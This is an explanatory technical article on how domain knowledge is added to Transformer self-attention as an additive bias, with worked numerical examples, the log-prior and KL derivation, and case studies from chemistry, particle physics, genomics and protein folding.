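# Adding domain knowledge to self-attention as a bias, and what it does for interpretability and robustness

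## What does it mean to add domain knowledge to attention?

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a set of items, called tokens, and computes how much each token should draw on every other. This operation is called self-attention. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words, but they can also be the atoms of a molecule, the particles from a collision, the genes active in a cell or the squares of a weather map. People in these fields already know a good deal about which items affect which. Chemists, for example, know which atoms share a bond, and biologists have catalogued which genes regulate which others. An attention bias is one way to give a Transformer that knowledge. It is a table of numbers, one for each pair of tokens, that the network adds to its own learned attention scores. Many researchers who build these tables expect them to make predictions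 not only more accurate but also easier to interpret and more reliable when conditions change.

### How self-attention works, and where the bias enters

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which three learned matrices turn into three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, itself included, by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. It then divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of components in the query and key vectors, to get the content score for that pair of tokens. Without this division, longer vectors would give larger scores, because if the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance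 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave training with almost no signal to learn from.

The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all keys. For each query, this gives attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. The updated token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

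A Transformer performs this operation many times. Each attention layer in the original model ran eight copies, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The part of the model that processes the source sentence stacked six such layers. After each attention step, a small feed-forward network transforms every token separately. A prediction therefore depends on many quantities besides any single attention weight, which matters when someone uses that weight to explain the prediction.

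With a bias, the formula for one head becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row. Jenson, Navott and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes*, write it in this form and introduce B as the term that "injects domain knowledge into the attention kernel". B has a row for each query token and a column for each key token. The entry in row i and column j is the additive bias for that pair. Content score plus additive bias gives the attention score, also called a logit, which is the number that enters the softmax. Taken by itself, a positive entry raises the share of token j in the update of token i, at the expense of the other tokens, and a negative entry lowers it. In the simplest designs B is a prior matrix, the table of known relations itself, multiplied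 by a single number λ, the bias scale. *You Need Better Attention Priors* reads such a term as a log-prior, the logarithm of a probability distribution over keys.

For example, ethanol without its hydrogens is two carbons and an oxygen in a row. If the network is updating the oxygen and all three content scores are equal, each atom has a weight of 0.33. Adding a bias of 1 for atoms that share a bond raises the neighbouring carbon's weight to 0.58 and lowers the weights of the far carbon and the oxygen itself to 0.21 each. If training has instead given the far carbon a content score 2 points above the others, its weight is 0.79 without the bias and 0.67 with it. The bias changes the weights, but a large enough learned score can still outweigh it.

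In *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*, Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021) built a working version for molecules, called Graphormer. They count the steps on the shortest path between every two atoms. Each path length has its own learned number, the same in all layers, which goes into B. A second term averages a learned score for the features of the bonds along that path, such as their type. The structure of the table thus comes from chemistry, while training sets the size and sign of its entries.

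### From word order to subject knowledge

Biases of this kind began as a way to represent word order. Plain self-attention ignores order, so Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine patterns to the input vectors. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, put order into the attention score instead. They learned a vector for each offset between two words, up to a maximum distance, and added it to the key before the dot product with the query. The same offset can therefore contribute a different amount for different queries. Without position information, their English-to-German model scored 12.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With offsets of up to two words, it scored 25.8. Shaw and colleagues credited a 2016 model by Parikh and colleagues with an earlier distance bias. They also presented word order as a special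 case of a method that could represent any relation between two tokens that can be drawn as a labelled graph.

The term then became simpler. *Position-aware Self-attention with Relative Positional Encodings for Slot Filling* (2018) computed a separate position score and added it to the content score before normalising. *Simple, Fast, Accurate Intent Classification and Slot Labeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) kept the learned vectors but added a learned number for each range of distances. The language model T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), dropped the vectors. Each of its heads has 32 learned numbers, one for each range of distances. The ranges widen up to an offset of 128, beyond which all distances are treated as the same. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a review, summarises the result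 as "content similarity + distance preference". *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) simplified the term further, to a penalty that grows in proportion to distance. The review places rotary encoding in the next generation. This method rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so it needs no separate term for each pair.

Atoms and genes do not form a sequence, however, and the table of pairs remained useful for them. *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (Qu, Li and Qian, 2022) classifies jets, the sprays of particles that a collision produces. For each pair of particles, it computes four quantities from energy and momentum, including the angular distance between the particles and the mass of the pair as a whole. A small network turns these quantities into entries of B. *TopoFlow* (Kheder, Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts air pollution over China and uses differences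 in altitude as the bias, since pollutants spread downhill more easily than uphill. *Cross-Domain Feature Expansion for Tabular Medical Data via Knowledge Graphs Injection* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) fills in missing laboratory measurements. Its matrix links two measurements, such as a bacterium and a metabolite, if they share a neighbour in a biomedical knowledge graph.

A bias based on position can also express subject knowledge. In an example from Jenson and colleagues, a sick person cannot infect a healthy one ten miles away, so a bias for modelling an outbreak should fade with distance. T5's bias also depends on distance, but here the distance is geographic and the reason for using it comes from epidemiology.

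### Other ways to supply the same knowledge

The most obvious alternative is to put the knowledge into the input, as extra features of each token, and let the model learn how to use it. Ying and colleagues trained several variants of Graphormer on a quantum-chemistry dataset of more than 3.8 million molecules, which allows a direct comparison. The mean error was 0.2276 with no information on how the atoms connect, 0.1483 with input features computed from the pattern of bonds, and 0.1427 with the distance bias. Bond types, added at a later stage, gave an error of 0.1328 through the atoms' features and 0.1304 through the bias. Most of the gain therefore came from having the knowledge at all. The bias did slightly better than the input features, but with one figure per variant and no measure of spread, the evidence for that small difference is much weaker than the evidence for the large drop.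 Some models use both routes. The model by Kheder and colleagues receives the terrain map as an input and as a bias, which makes it harder to tell which contributes more to a good forecast.

A second alternative leaves the attention formula unchanged and adds a loss to the training objective, a penalty that grows as the attention departs from a target pattern. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) used such a loss to train one head to put its weight on each word's grammatical parent. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy et al., 2025) does something similar for images, pushing each patch's attention towards patches of the same object. This method requires the domain knowledge only during training, which is useful when parse trees or object outlines won't be available later. But nothing in the formula keeps the attention close to the target after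 training.

The form of the penalty also matters. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) first penalised attention on the background of the video. The network could satisfy this by putting all its attention on a few foreground tokens and ignoring the rest of the signer, and translation was slightly worse than with no penalty (7.81 against 8.06 BLEU-4). A loss that compared the whole attention distribution with a target spread over the hands and face did better. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), supervising the attention weights directly did not work, and the loss had to be applied to the scores before the softmax.

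The hard mask, the strictest option, sets the bias to minus infinity for forbidden pairs, so the softmax gives them an attention weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues already used one to stop their model from attending to words it had not yet produced. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain self-attention amounts to assuming a graph in which every token connects to every other, and that a mask deletes connections from this graph. The danger is that the knowledge behind the mask may be incomplete. In *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer*, Milia, Tshimanga and colleagues (2026) restrict attention to catalogued links between genes. They acknowledge that their model cannot override the catalogue even where the data strongly support a new link, and for future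 work they suggest a finite penalty, which would be an ordinary additive bias.

The model still uses an additive bias when it makes predictions, so the prior matrix has to be available then too. The advantage is that the bias can be added to a network that someone else has already trained. Zhou and colleagues did this with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. They first had to switch off the preprocessing that shuffled the columns, because it would have applied the matrix entries to the wrong pairs of columns.

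### The claim for interpretability and robustness

The idea that attention helps people understand a model is as old as the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues remarked in passing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and Qu and colleagues, also in passing, wrote that the pair bias in the protein model AlphaFold2 "helps improve the model explainability". Milia and colleagues make the full argument. In an ordinary Transformer any gene can attend to any other, so the network learns dependencies from statistical co-variation alone. With few labelled cells or dissimilar patient groups, it can fit correlations that exist only in one dataset, and its predictions are then "neither robust nor biologically interpretable". They argue that a prior from decades of genetics should correct both faults by ruling out solutions that make no biological sense. Zhou and colleagues argue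 more modestly that they expect their finite bias to reduce overfitting to spurious correlations.

The diagnosis has some support. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies heads in chest X-ray models that concentrate on annotations in the corner of the image rather than the lungs. *QUEST* (2026) reproduces the problem in a toy task where some training examples carry an extra signal that gives away the answer. In the failed runs, the key vectors of the marked tokens kept growing longer during training, which drew attention to the answer only when the signal was present. A model that relies on this signal reaches about 20 to 40% test accuracy.

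Adding a prior does not necessarily stop attention from relying on accidental correlations. An accidental correlation may well be between two tokens that the prior matrix also links, in which case the bias strengthens it. The content scores can also still grow when the bias is finite, as the ethanol example shows. Whether a prior helps therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on what "interpretability" and "robustness" mean.

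### Plausibility, faithfulness and robustness

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why a model made a given prediction. Papers in this area often present a map of attention weights as the explanation, though researchers dispute whether such weights explain anything. A good explanation can mean a plausible one or a faithful one, and these are different qualities. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to someone who knows the domain, and it can be measured by comparing the explanation with the words or regions that experts mark as relevant. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. A common check of faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes.

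A plausible explanation is not always faithful. If an X-ray model relies on a label in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation points to the corner and looks absurd to a radiologist, while a map that highlights the lungs looks sensible but is wrong. Papers do not always distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Interpretable Air Pollution Forecasting by Physics-Guided Spatiotemporal Decoupling* (2025) describes a forecast for a street in Stockholm in which up to 92% of the attributed contribution comes from the upwind station once the wind turns south-westerly. The paper concludes that this "confirms the model learned a physically meaningful transport representation", but it only shows that the explanation is plausible. Testing faithfulness would require removing the upwind station's data and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly.

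This point needs particular care in models with an additive bias. The prior is already in their attention scores, so the attention map will resemble textbook knowledge to some extent by construction. With a hard mask, such as the one Milia and colleagues use, the map can show only catalogued links.

Robustness is how well a model's predictions hold up when something changes. The change can be in the source of the data, the amount of noise, the number of training examples or the correctness of the prior, or it can be a deliberate attack. A model may cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so calling it robust means little without specifying the change.

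Higher accuracy is not evidence for any of these properties. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a model that relies on corner labels will do well on new images with the same labels. Position information doubled the BLEU score in Shaw and colleagues' experiments, but this doesn't show that the attention weights became better explanations. In the gene study, the model without a prior reached an accuracy of 0.908 and the model with the mask 0.911 on the same set of genes and the full training data, a difference well within the variation between runs. Yet when Milia and colleagues trained the unconstrained model ten times, the top-ranked genes hardly overlapped between runs, and a biologist could not tell from the accuracy figures alone which gene list to believe.

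## What does the bias do to the attention weights, mathematically?

Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding b to one key's score multiplies that key's unnormalized weight by e^b. The softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This explains most of what an additive bias can and cannot do, including why it can be read as a log-prior.

### Attention as a compromise with a prior

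Take a single query. Write s_j for the content score of key j and p_j for its attention weight. A prior π is a second set of weights, positive and summing to 1, that expresses how much each key should matter before the content comes into it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far p departs from π. For each key, take the logarithm of the ratio p_j/π_j, then average these logarithms using the weights p:

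KL(p‖π) = Σ p_j log(p_j/π_j)

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows fastest when p puts a lot of weight on a key that π gives almost none.

Now look for the weights that maximise

Σ p_j s_j − KL(p‖π)

The first term is the expected score, the average content score under the weights p. On its own it would put all the weight on the highest-scoring key. The second term pulls the weights back towards the prior. Atri (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length Aware Attention Priors*, states the problem in this form and solves it with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the condition that the weights sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p_j is zero:

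s_j − log(p_j/π_j) − 1 − μ = 0

Solving for the weight gives log p_j = s_j + log π_j − (1 + μ). The last term is the same for every key, so p_j is proportional to π_j e^(s_j), and the condition on the sum fixes the constant:

p_j = π_j e^(s_j) / Σ_k π_k e^(s_k)

The attention weights p that maximize the expected score minus the KL divergence from π are softmax(s + log π). This maximum is unique because the expected score is linear in p and the KL divergence is strictly convex. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) gives the full proof, which requires every π_j to be above zero.

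Ordinary attention has a uniform prior. With n keys, log π_j is −log n for every key, and this constant cancels in the softmax. The KL divergence of p from a uniform prior is log n minus the entropy of p, which measures how evenly p is spread. Ordinary attention therefore balances a high expected score against an even spread, while attention with a non-uniform prior balances the score against closeness to that prior.

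Suppose three keys have content scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the prior from domain knowledge is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which gives the most weight to the key with the lowest score. Adding the logarithms of the prior (−2.30, −1.61 and −0.36) to the content scores gives attention scores of −0.30, −0.61 and −0.36. The table compares three ways to distribute the weight.

| | Weights | Expected score | KL from the prior | Difference |
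|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| The prior alone | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Attention with the log-prior | 0.37, 0.27, 0.35 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Doubling the log-prior (setting the bias scale λ to 2) changes the weights to 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. This is the same as squaring the prior and rescaling it, so the model in effect uses a prior of (0.02, 0.07, 0.91), which is more extreme than the one the experts supplied. Doubling the KL penalty instead gives 0.21, 0.25 and 0.54. A very large penalty reproduces the prior, while a very large λ goes beyond it and puts all the weight on the key with the highest prior probability.

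Any finite bias can be read as a log-prior, because exponentiating a row of B and rescaling it to sum to 1 gives a probability distribution. In the ethanol example, a bias of 1 for bonded atoms gives the oxygen atom a prior of 0.58 for the neighbouring carbon and 0.21 each for the far carbon and itself. Litman derives the linear distance penalty used in language models in the same way, from a prior that decays exponentially with distance. But the derivation would also work for a table of random numbers, so it explains how attention combines a prior with the scores but is not evidence that the prior is right.

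Litman also reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with π as the prior, e^(s_j) as the likelihood and the attention weights as the posterior. The algebra matches, but the content scores are learned to reduce the model's training error, not to make e^(s_j) the probability of observed data under a hypothesis, as a likelihood is in Bayesian statistics. An attention weight of 0.37 therefore does not mean there is a 37% probability that the key is relevant.

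### How much evidence it takes to overrule a prior

Dividing the weights of two keys removes the denominator they share and leaves the odds formula:

p_j/p_k = (π_j/π_k) · e^(s_j − s_k)

The ratio of key j's attention weight to key k's is their prior odds, π_j/π_k, multiplied by exp(s_j − s_k), so no other key affects it. Key j gets more weight than key k when s_j − s_k exceeds log(π_k/π_j), or, for any additive bias, b_k − b_j. In the example, the prior favours the third key over the first by 7 to 1, so the first key needs a content score more than log 7 ≈ 1.95 higher. Its score is 2 higher, and it gets slightly more weight (0.37 against 0.35). With λ = 2, the prior odds become 49 to 1 and the necessary gap rises to 3.89, so the third key gets much more weight than the first.

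The gap in content scores needed to offset a prior grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so a prior of 100 to 1 requires a gap of 4.6 and a prior of 10,000 to 1 requires 9.2. Under the assumptions behind the division by √d, content scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A gap of 4.6 is therefore rare in an untrained network, but the formula doesn't prevent training from producing one.

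The opposite case, where the content scores barely differ, matters for anyone who reads attention maps. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, prove that every weight lies between π_j e^(−ω) and π_j e^ω, where ω is the difference between the highest and lowest content scores for that query. If ω is 0.1, each weight is within about 11% of its prior value, so the map is almost a copy of the table that the designers put in. Atri expects priors to matter most in small models with little data, where content scores are noisy, and to matter less as models grow. This is plausible, but it is more a prediction than a finding, because Atri tested the method only on WikiText-2, a small text corpus.

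A model that can overrule a wrong prior may still be slow to learn to do so. Litman derives how the training loss changes with each score. At a temperature of 1, the derivative is

−p_j (u_j − ū)

where u_j is the rate at which the loss would fall if key j received more weight, and ū is the average of these rates under the current weights. The training signal for a pair is thus proportional to the weight that the pair already has. If the prior starts a useful key at a weight of 0.001, its score gets a far weaker push than it would from a weight of 0.3. The query and key matrices serve all pairs at once, so the score can also rise as a by-product of training on other pairs. Even so, a strong prior affects what a network learns as well as how it weighs what it has learned.

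### What cancels, and what nothing can overrule

Adding the same constant c to every score in a row multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^c, so the attention weights don't change. A bias therefore affects the weights only if it differs between keys. For this reason, *A Physics-Informed Fourier-Wavelet Transformer for Multiscale Computational Fluid Dynamics Surrogate Modeling* (Chakraborty, Pan and Chen, 2026) rules out a bias that depends only on the query.

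Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so some rows in a table of known relations may have no effect. Suppose the entries are 1 for related genes and 0 for unrelated ones. A gene related to every gene, including itself, has a row of ones, and a gene related to none has a row of zeros. Both rows produce ordinary attention. A plot of the prior matrix can therefore mislead, because a uniformly bright row looks important. Litman and Guo subtract the row average before plotting their log-prior, which removes the part that has no effect.

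A bias also cannot make every key irrelevant, because the weights must sum to 1 whatever the bias. This caused a problem in the model of forces between atoms in *Transformer Atomic Cluster Expansion* (Ahlawat, 2026). Each atom attends to its neighbours within a cutoff distance, and a neighbour's influence should fade smoothly to zero at the cutoff. The model multiplies the exponential of each score by a factor f that falls from 1 to 0 with distance, which is the same as adding log f to the score. But if an atom has only one neighbour, f appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the weight stays at 1 right up to the cutoff.

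Ahlawat solves this by adding 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to adding an extra key with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. For a single neighbour with a score of 0, the weight is then f/(1 + f). This is 0.33 halfway to the cutoff, where f is 0.5, and less than 0.01 nine tenths of the way there. The weights on real neighbours now sum to less than 1, and a constant added to all their scores no longer cancels, because it changes their share relative to the extra key.

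A hard mask is the limit of a bias b_j as it goes to minus infinity. As b_j falls, the key's prior probability approaches zero, and the content-score gap needed to overcome the bias grows without limit. In the KL formulation, any weight on a key with zero prior probability makes the divergence infinite, so the best weight is exactly zero. Because the training signal is proportional to the weight, it is also zero, and the network learns nothing about the masked pair from that head. A bias of −10 can look the same on an attention map, but it sets odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the key, which a content-score gap of more than 10 still reverses.

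### Adding or multiplying

Some models multiply the content scores by the table instead of adding it. *Using Prior Knowledge to Guide BERT's Attention in Semantic Textual Matching Tasks* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this to make BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, attend more to words with similar meanings when it compares two sentences. The researchers built a similarity matrix from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Synonyms have a similarity of 1, and other pairs get a value between 0 and 1 that reflects their distance in WordNet. Function words such as "into" and words missing from WordNet get 0. In the first layer, the model multiplies each content score by the similarity of the pair.

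Multiplying the score by the similarity works as intended only if the score is positive. Suppose two keys both have a content score of 2, with similarities of 1 and 0.1. The products are 2 and 0.2, and the more similar key receives 0.86 of the weight. If both scores are −2, the products are −2 and −0.2, and the less similar key receives 0.86. A low similarity moves any score towards zero, which raises a negative score. A similarity of 0 fixes the score at 0 whatever the content, so the pair still receives some weight, and more than any pair whose score is negative.

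Multiplying content scores by a table is a problem because the sign of a score has no meaning in ordinary attention. Scores of (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −2) differ by a constant and give identical weights. Multiplying them by a table of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gives the third key a weight of 0.29 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, while adding the logarithm of the table gives it 0.35 in both. BERT's pretraining did not favor one constant over another, so the effect of the similarity matrix on the original network is partly arbitrary. But Xia and colleagues trained the network further with the matrix in place, which allows the scores to adapt, and they report small gains in accuracy on their smaller datasets.

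Two other papers work around the sign problem by removing negative scores. *DA-Transformer* (Wu, Wu and Huang, 2020) multiplies content scores by a coefficient that depends on the distance between two words, but first sets all negative scores to zero. *A Bird's-eye View of Reranking* (2022), on ordering lists of items, uses softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, for the same purpose. Both methods restore the intended direction, but the network can no longer give an irrelevant word or item a negative score. If one key scores 3 and a hundred irrelevant keys score 0, the hundred together still get 83% of the attention weight.

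Wu and colleagues prefer multiplication because an additive term can give a high weight to a word that has little to do with the query but is at a favoured distance. This follows from the odds formula, in which the prior has its full effect however weak the content score is. However, the network can offset an additive bias with a strongly negative content score. Their model beat four other designs on news classification, with 93.7% accuracy against 93.4% for the runner-up, but the designs differ in too many ways to show whether multiplying is better than adding.

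Multiplying by the table entry after the exponential avoids the sign problem. The weight is then proportional to the entry times e^(s_j), which is equivalent to adding a log-prior to the score. A zero entry would then act as a hard mask, so Xia and colleagues would have had to give function words a small positive value.

### Why the bias and the content score are hard to separate

The softmax receives only the sum of the content score and the additive bias, and many different splits give the same sum. Suppose a network trains with the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) but predicts best with the weights ordinary attention gave, which were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It can learn content scores of 4.30, 2.61 and 0.36, which adding the log-prior brings back to 2, 1 and 0, so the prior has no effect on the resulting weights. The network can also learn to duplicate the prior. If the content scores include a copy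 of log π, the model behaves as though λ were 2 instead of 1.

The training loss depends on a pair's bias and content score only through their sum, so its derivative with respect to each is the same, and it doesn't favour one split between them over another. The split depends on the starting point, the learning rates, any penalty on large parameters, and whether the table is fixed or learned. A learned λ is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on the prior, because the content score may also encode part of the prior or may be cancelling it.

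This freedom is limited, because a query-key product with d components can reproduce exactly only tables of rank d or less (sums of at most d row-times-column patterns), plus any constant per row. A table for 2,000 genes may have a higher rank. The token vectors must also contain the information needed to reproduce the table. In a gene model, each gene has its own identity, so the network can in principle learn a gene-by-gene table. But two carbon atoms in a molecule may start with identical vectors, and then the first layer cannot determine from the vectors alone which one is bonded to the oxygen. Later layers can do so more easily, because earlier layers have mixed information about neighbours into each atom's vector. Cancelling or copying the bias is easy in the air pollution model by Kheder and colleagues, because terrain is in both its input and its bias.

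Litman and Guo use this equivalence to write their log-prior as a dot product of extra query and key components, so that standard attention software can compute the biased weights without a separate table. They reserve different components for content and for position, and describe the result for one head as "an explicit, interpretable inductive bias without modifying content scores". The separation holds in the formula, but the content components can still learn to work with or against the prior. This happens in their toy experiment, where each token in a sequence copies the first token, copies the previous one or is random. The learned prior correctly peaks at the previous token, but it also has periodic peaks at other distances. The content scores have to cancel these extra peaks, so someone who read only the prior would overestimate the model's attention at those distances.

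The prior matrix therefore reliably records what the designers supplied, but it is a poor guide to how the model uses it. The attention weights reflect the combined effect of the prior and the data, but they don't show how much each contributes.

Switching off the bias in a trained model can also mislead about what the domain knowledge contributed. In the network that learned to cancel its prior, removing the bias changes the attention weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The predictions may change as well, which looks like reliance on domain knowledge, even though the intact model attends exactly as a model without that knowledge would. The test measures how the trained parts depend on each other. Measuring what the knowledge contributed requires training the model again without the prior, or with a randomised prior that has the same density of relations.

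### What a bias inside the softmax cannot express

Because the weights for each query sum to 1, there are also functions that no bias inside the softmax can produce. A type of network is a universal approximator if, given enough size, it can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that Transformers are universal approximators when they add a trainable vector for each position to the input. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that they are not when their only position information is a bias inside the softmax, however deep or wide they are.

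If all the input tokens are identical, their value vectors are identical too. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, as long as the weights sum to 1, so every token receives the same update. The feed-forward network then treats each token in the same way, so the tokens stay identical through every layer. The network therefore cannot number the tokens 1, 2, 3, or single out the first one, even if B is an arbitrary function of the input.

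The same argument applies to tables of domain knowledge. Propane without its hydrogens is three carbons in a row, and the middle one has two neighbours while the others have one. If all three carbons enter with the same features, a bias based on bonds or path lengths cannot give the middle one a different output, even though the table shows the difference. This is because a bias controls where information comes from, which makes no difference when every source holds the same information. Supplying the number of bonds as an input feature solves the problem.

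Luo and colleagues tested the limit by having Transformers output the position of each token in random sequences of 128 tokens. A Transformer with T5's distance bias stayed below 60% accuracy. Accuracy reached 100% when they multiplied the attention weights, after the softmax, by a learned number for each offset between tokens, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1.

Adding the change to Graphormer also improved its predictions on real molecules. The mean error for a solubility-related property fell from 0.122 to 0.086 on 12,000 molecules and from 0.052 to 0.028 on the full set of 250,000, averaged over four runs. On the larger quantum-chemistry dataset, the error fell only from 0.1264 to 0.1238. Atoms in real molecules are rarely all alike, so these gains don't show that the case in the proof was affecting Graphormer. The extra numbers also give the model a second way to use distance.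 They make it somewhat harder to interpret, since the products are no longer shares of a whole and can be negative. Ahlawat's extra term in the denominator also removes the restriction, because it lets the total weight on real keys differ between queries.

*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys such results and still lists the limit as standing, among many proofs that Transformers remain universal after drastic simplification. Some of those proofs cover hard masks. A Transformer whose mask forbids most pairs of tokens can remain universal if each token attends to itself, a chain of permitted links runs through all the tokens, and information from any token can reach every other directly or through intermediaries. Designers of sparse language models choose their masks to meet these conditions, but a mask taken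 from a catalogue of gene regulation may not meet them. If the catalogue splits the genes into groups with no links between them, masked attention layers cannot carry information from one group to another, however many layers there are.

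## Where do the numbers in the bias come from?

The softmax accepts any table of numbers, so a bias contains only the knowledge used to fill the table. Designers have to choose a source of knowledge, turn it into one number for each pair of tokens, and decide how much of that conversion to leave to training. Some fix every entry in advance, while others specify only what an entry may depend on, such as the distance between two atoms, and let the network learn the rest.

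### Learned values for known relations

In Graphormer, the source is the bond diagram of the molecule. For atoms i and j, the attention score is

q_i·k_j/√d + b[φ(i, j)] + c_ij

where φ(i, j) is the number of bonds on the shortest path between the atoms, and b is a list of learned numbers, one for each path length. Two atoms may have no path between them, like the ions of a salt. Ying and colleagues label such pairs −1 and give them a learned number of their own. *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) adds a detail about long paths: the list stops at a maximum length, and all pairs at or beyond it share the last entry.

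When the network updates the oxygen in ethanol, it adds b[0] to the oxygen's own score, b[1] to the neighbouring carbon's and b[2] to the far carbon's. It must use the same b[2] for any two atoms that are two bonds apart, in every molecule and every layer. Ying and colleagues point out that atoms will attend more to their neighbours if the numbers decrease with distance, but the design does not require them to decrease.

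The last term, c_ij, describes the bonds along the path:

c_ij = (1/N) Σ_n x_n·w_n

Here N is the number of bonds on the path, x_n lists the features of the nth bond, and w_n is a learned vector for the nth position. Because each position has its own vector, a double bond next to the query can count for more or less than one further along. Two equally short paths connect atoms on opposite sides of a ring, and the model uses only one. If the bonds on the two paths differ, the entry depends on which path the software happens to pick.

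Ying and colleagues also add an artificial token that represents the whole molecule and connects to every atom. Its path length to each atom would be 1, the same as for a real bond, so they give these pairs a separate learned number. They also supply each atom's number of bonds as an input feature, which solves the propane problem. Adding this feature reduced the error on the quantum-chemistry dataset from 0.1427 to 0.1396.

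### Measurements passed through a learned encoder

The Particle Transformer starts from measurements rather than categories. For each pair of particles a and b in a jet, Qu and colleagues compute four quantities:

Δ = √((y_a − y_b)² + (φ_a − φ_b)²)

k_T = min(p_a, p_b) · Δ

z = min(p_a, p_b) / (p_a + p_b)

m² = (E_a + E_b)² − |**p**_a + **p**_b|²

The rapidity y describes a particle's direction relative to the beam, though it also depends on energy, and the angle φ gives its direction around the beam. E is the particle's energy, **p** its momentum vector and p the part of the momentum perpendicular to the beam. Δ is the angular distance between the two particles, and z is the lower-momentum particle's share of their momentum. k_T measures how much momentum that particle carries away sideways. m is the mass of the pair taken as one object, which equals the mass of the original particle if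 a heavy particle decayed into these two.

For two particles with transverse momenta of 100 and 25 GeV, a distance of 0.1 apart, k_T is 2.5 GeV, z is 0.2 and, if their own masses are negligible, m² is about 25 GeV². All four quantities, including the distance, have a few very large values, so the model uses their logarithms, here −2.30 for the distance, 0.92 for k_T, −1.61 for z and 3.22 for m². A small network takes the four logarithms for each pair and outputs eight numbers, one for each attention head. Each head has its own bias matrix, and all eight layers of attention between particles use the same set of matrices. The two final layers, which collect information from the particles to classify the jet, do not use this bias.

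All four quantities follow from each particle's energy and momentum, which are already in the network's input features, so the bias adds no new information. Physicists contribute the knowledge of which combinations matter. Without the bias, the dot product of a query and a key would have to approximate an angle or a mass from separate features. Qu and colleagues credit the model's advantage over a plain Transformer to this more efficient use of the same data.

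Later models rely on the pair table even more. *This is SParTA* (Baruah, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some layers of a successor, MIParT, use the encoded table as the attention score, without a content score, and that another model, IAFormer, does this throughout. The paper's own model, SParTA, adds the pair's combined momentum and combined energy, each as a fraction of the jet's, to the original four quantities. It also attaches a learned summary of 53 measurements of the whole jet to every pair, so the same two particles can get different numbers in different jets. Because the table grows with the square of the number of particles, SParTA computes it only for the particles with the most momentum.

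### A table that the network revises

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, called residues. It first collects the sequences of related proteins from databases and aligns them. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains that the alignment is useful because when two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create evolutionary pressure on the other to change. Residues that vary together across species are therefore probably close in space. If a related protein has a known structure, AlphaFold2 also takes the distances between that protein's residues as input.

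The network stores what it has worked out about residues i and j in a vector z_ij. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe, it projects this vector to a number and adds the number to the attention score when residue i attends to residue j within a sequence:

q_i·k_j/√d + w·z_ij

The attention step changes the representation of the aligned sequences, and the network then uses the new representation to update z_ij. For each sequence, it takes the outer product of the vectors for residues i and j (every component of one times every component of the other), then adds up the results over all sequences. Residues that vary together leave a consistent pattern in this sum. Jumper and colleagues note that earlier work made this update once, while AlphaFold2 makes it in each of its 48 blocks.

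A second kind of update uses geometry. If residue 1 is close to residue 2 and residue 2 is close to residue 3, then residues 1 and 3 cannot be far apart. AlphaFold2 therefore revises the vector for each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. One version of this update is itself an attention step with an additive bias from the third side.

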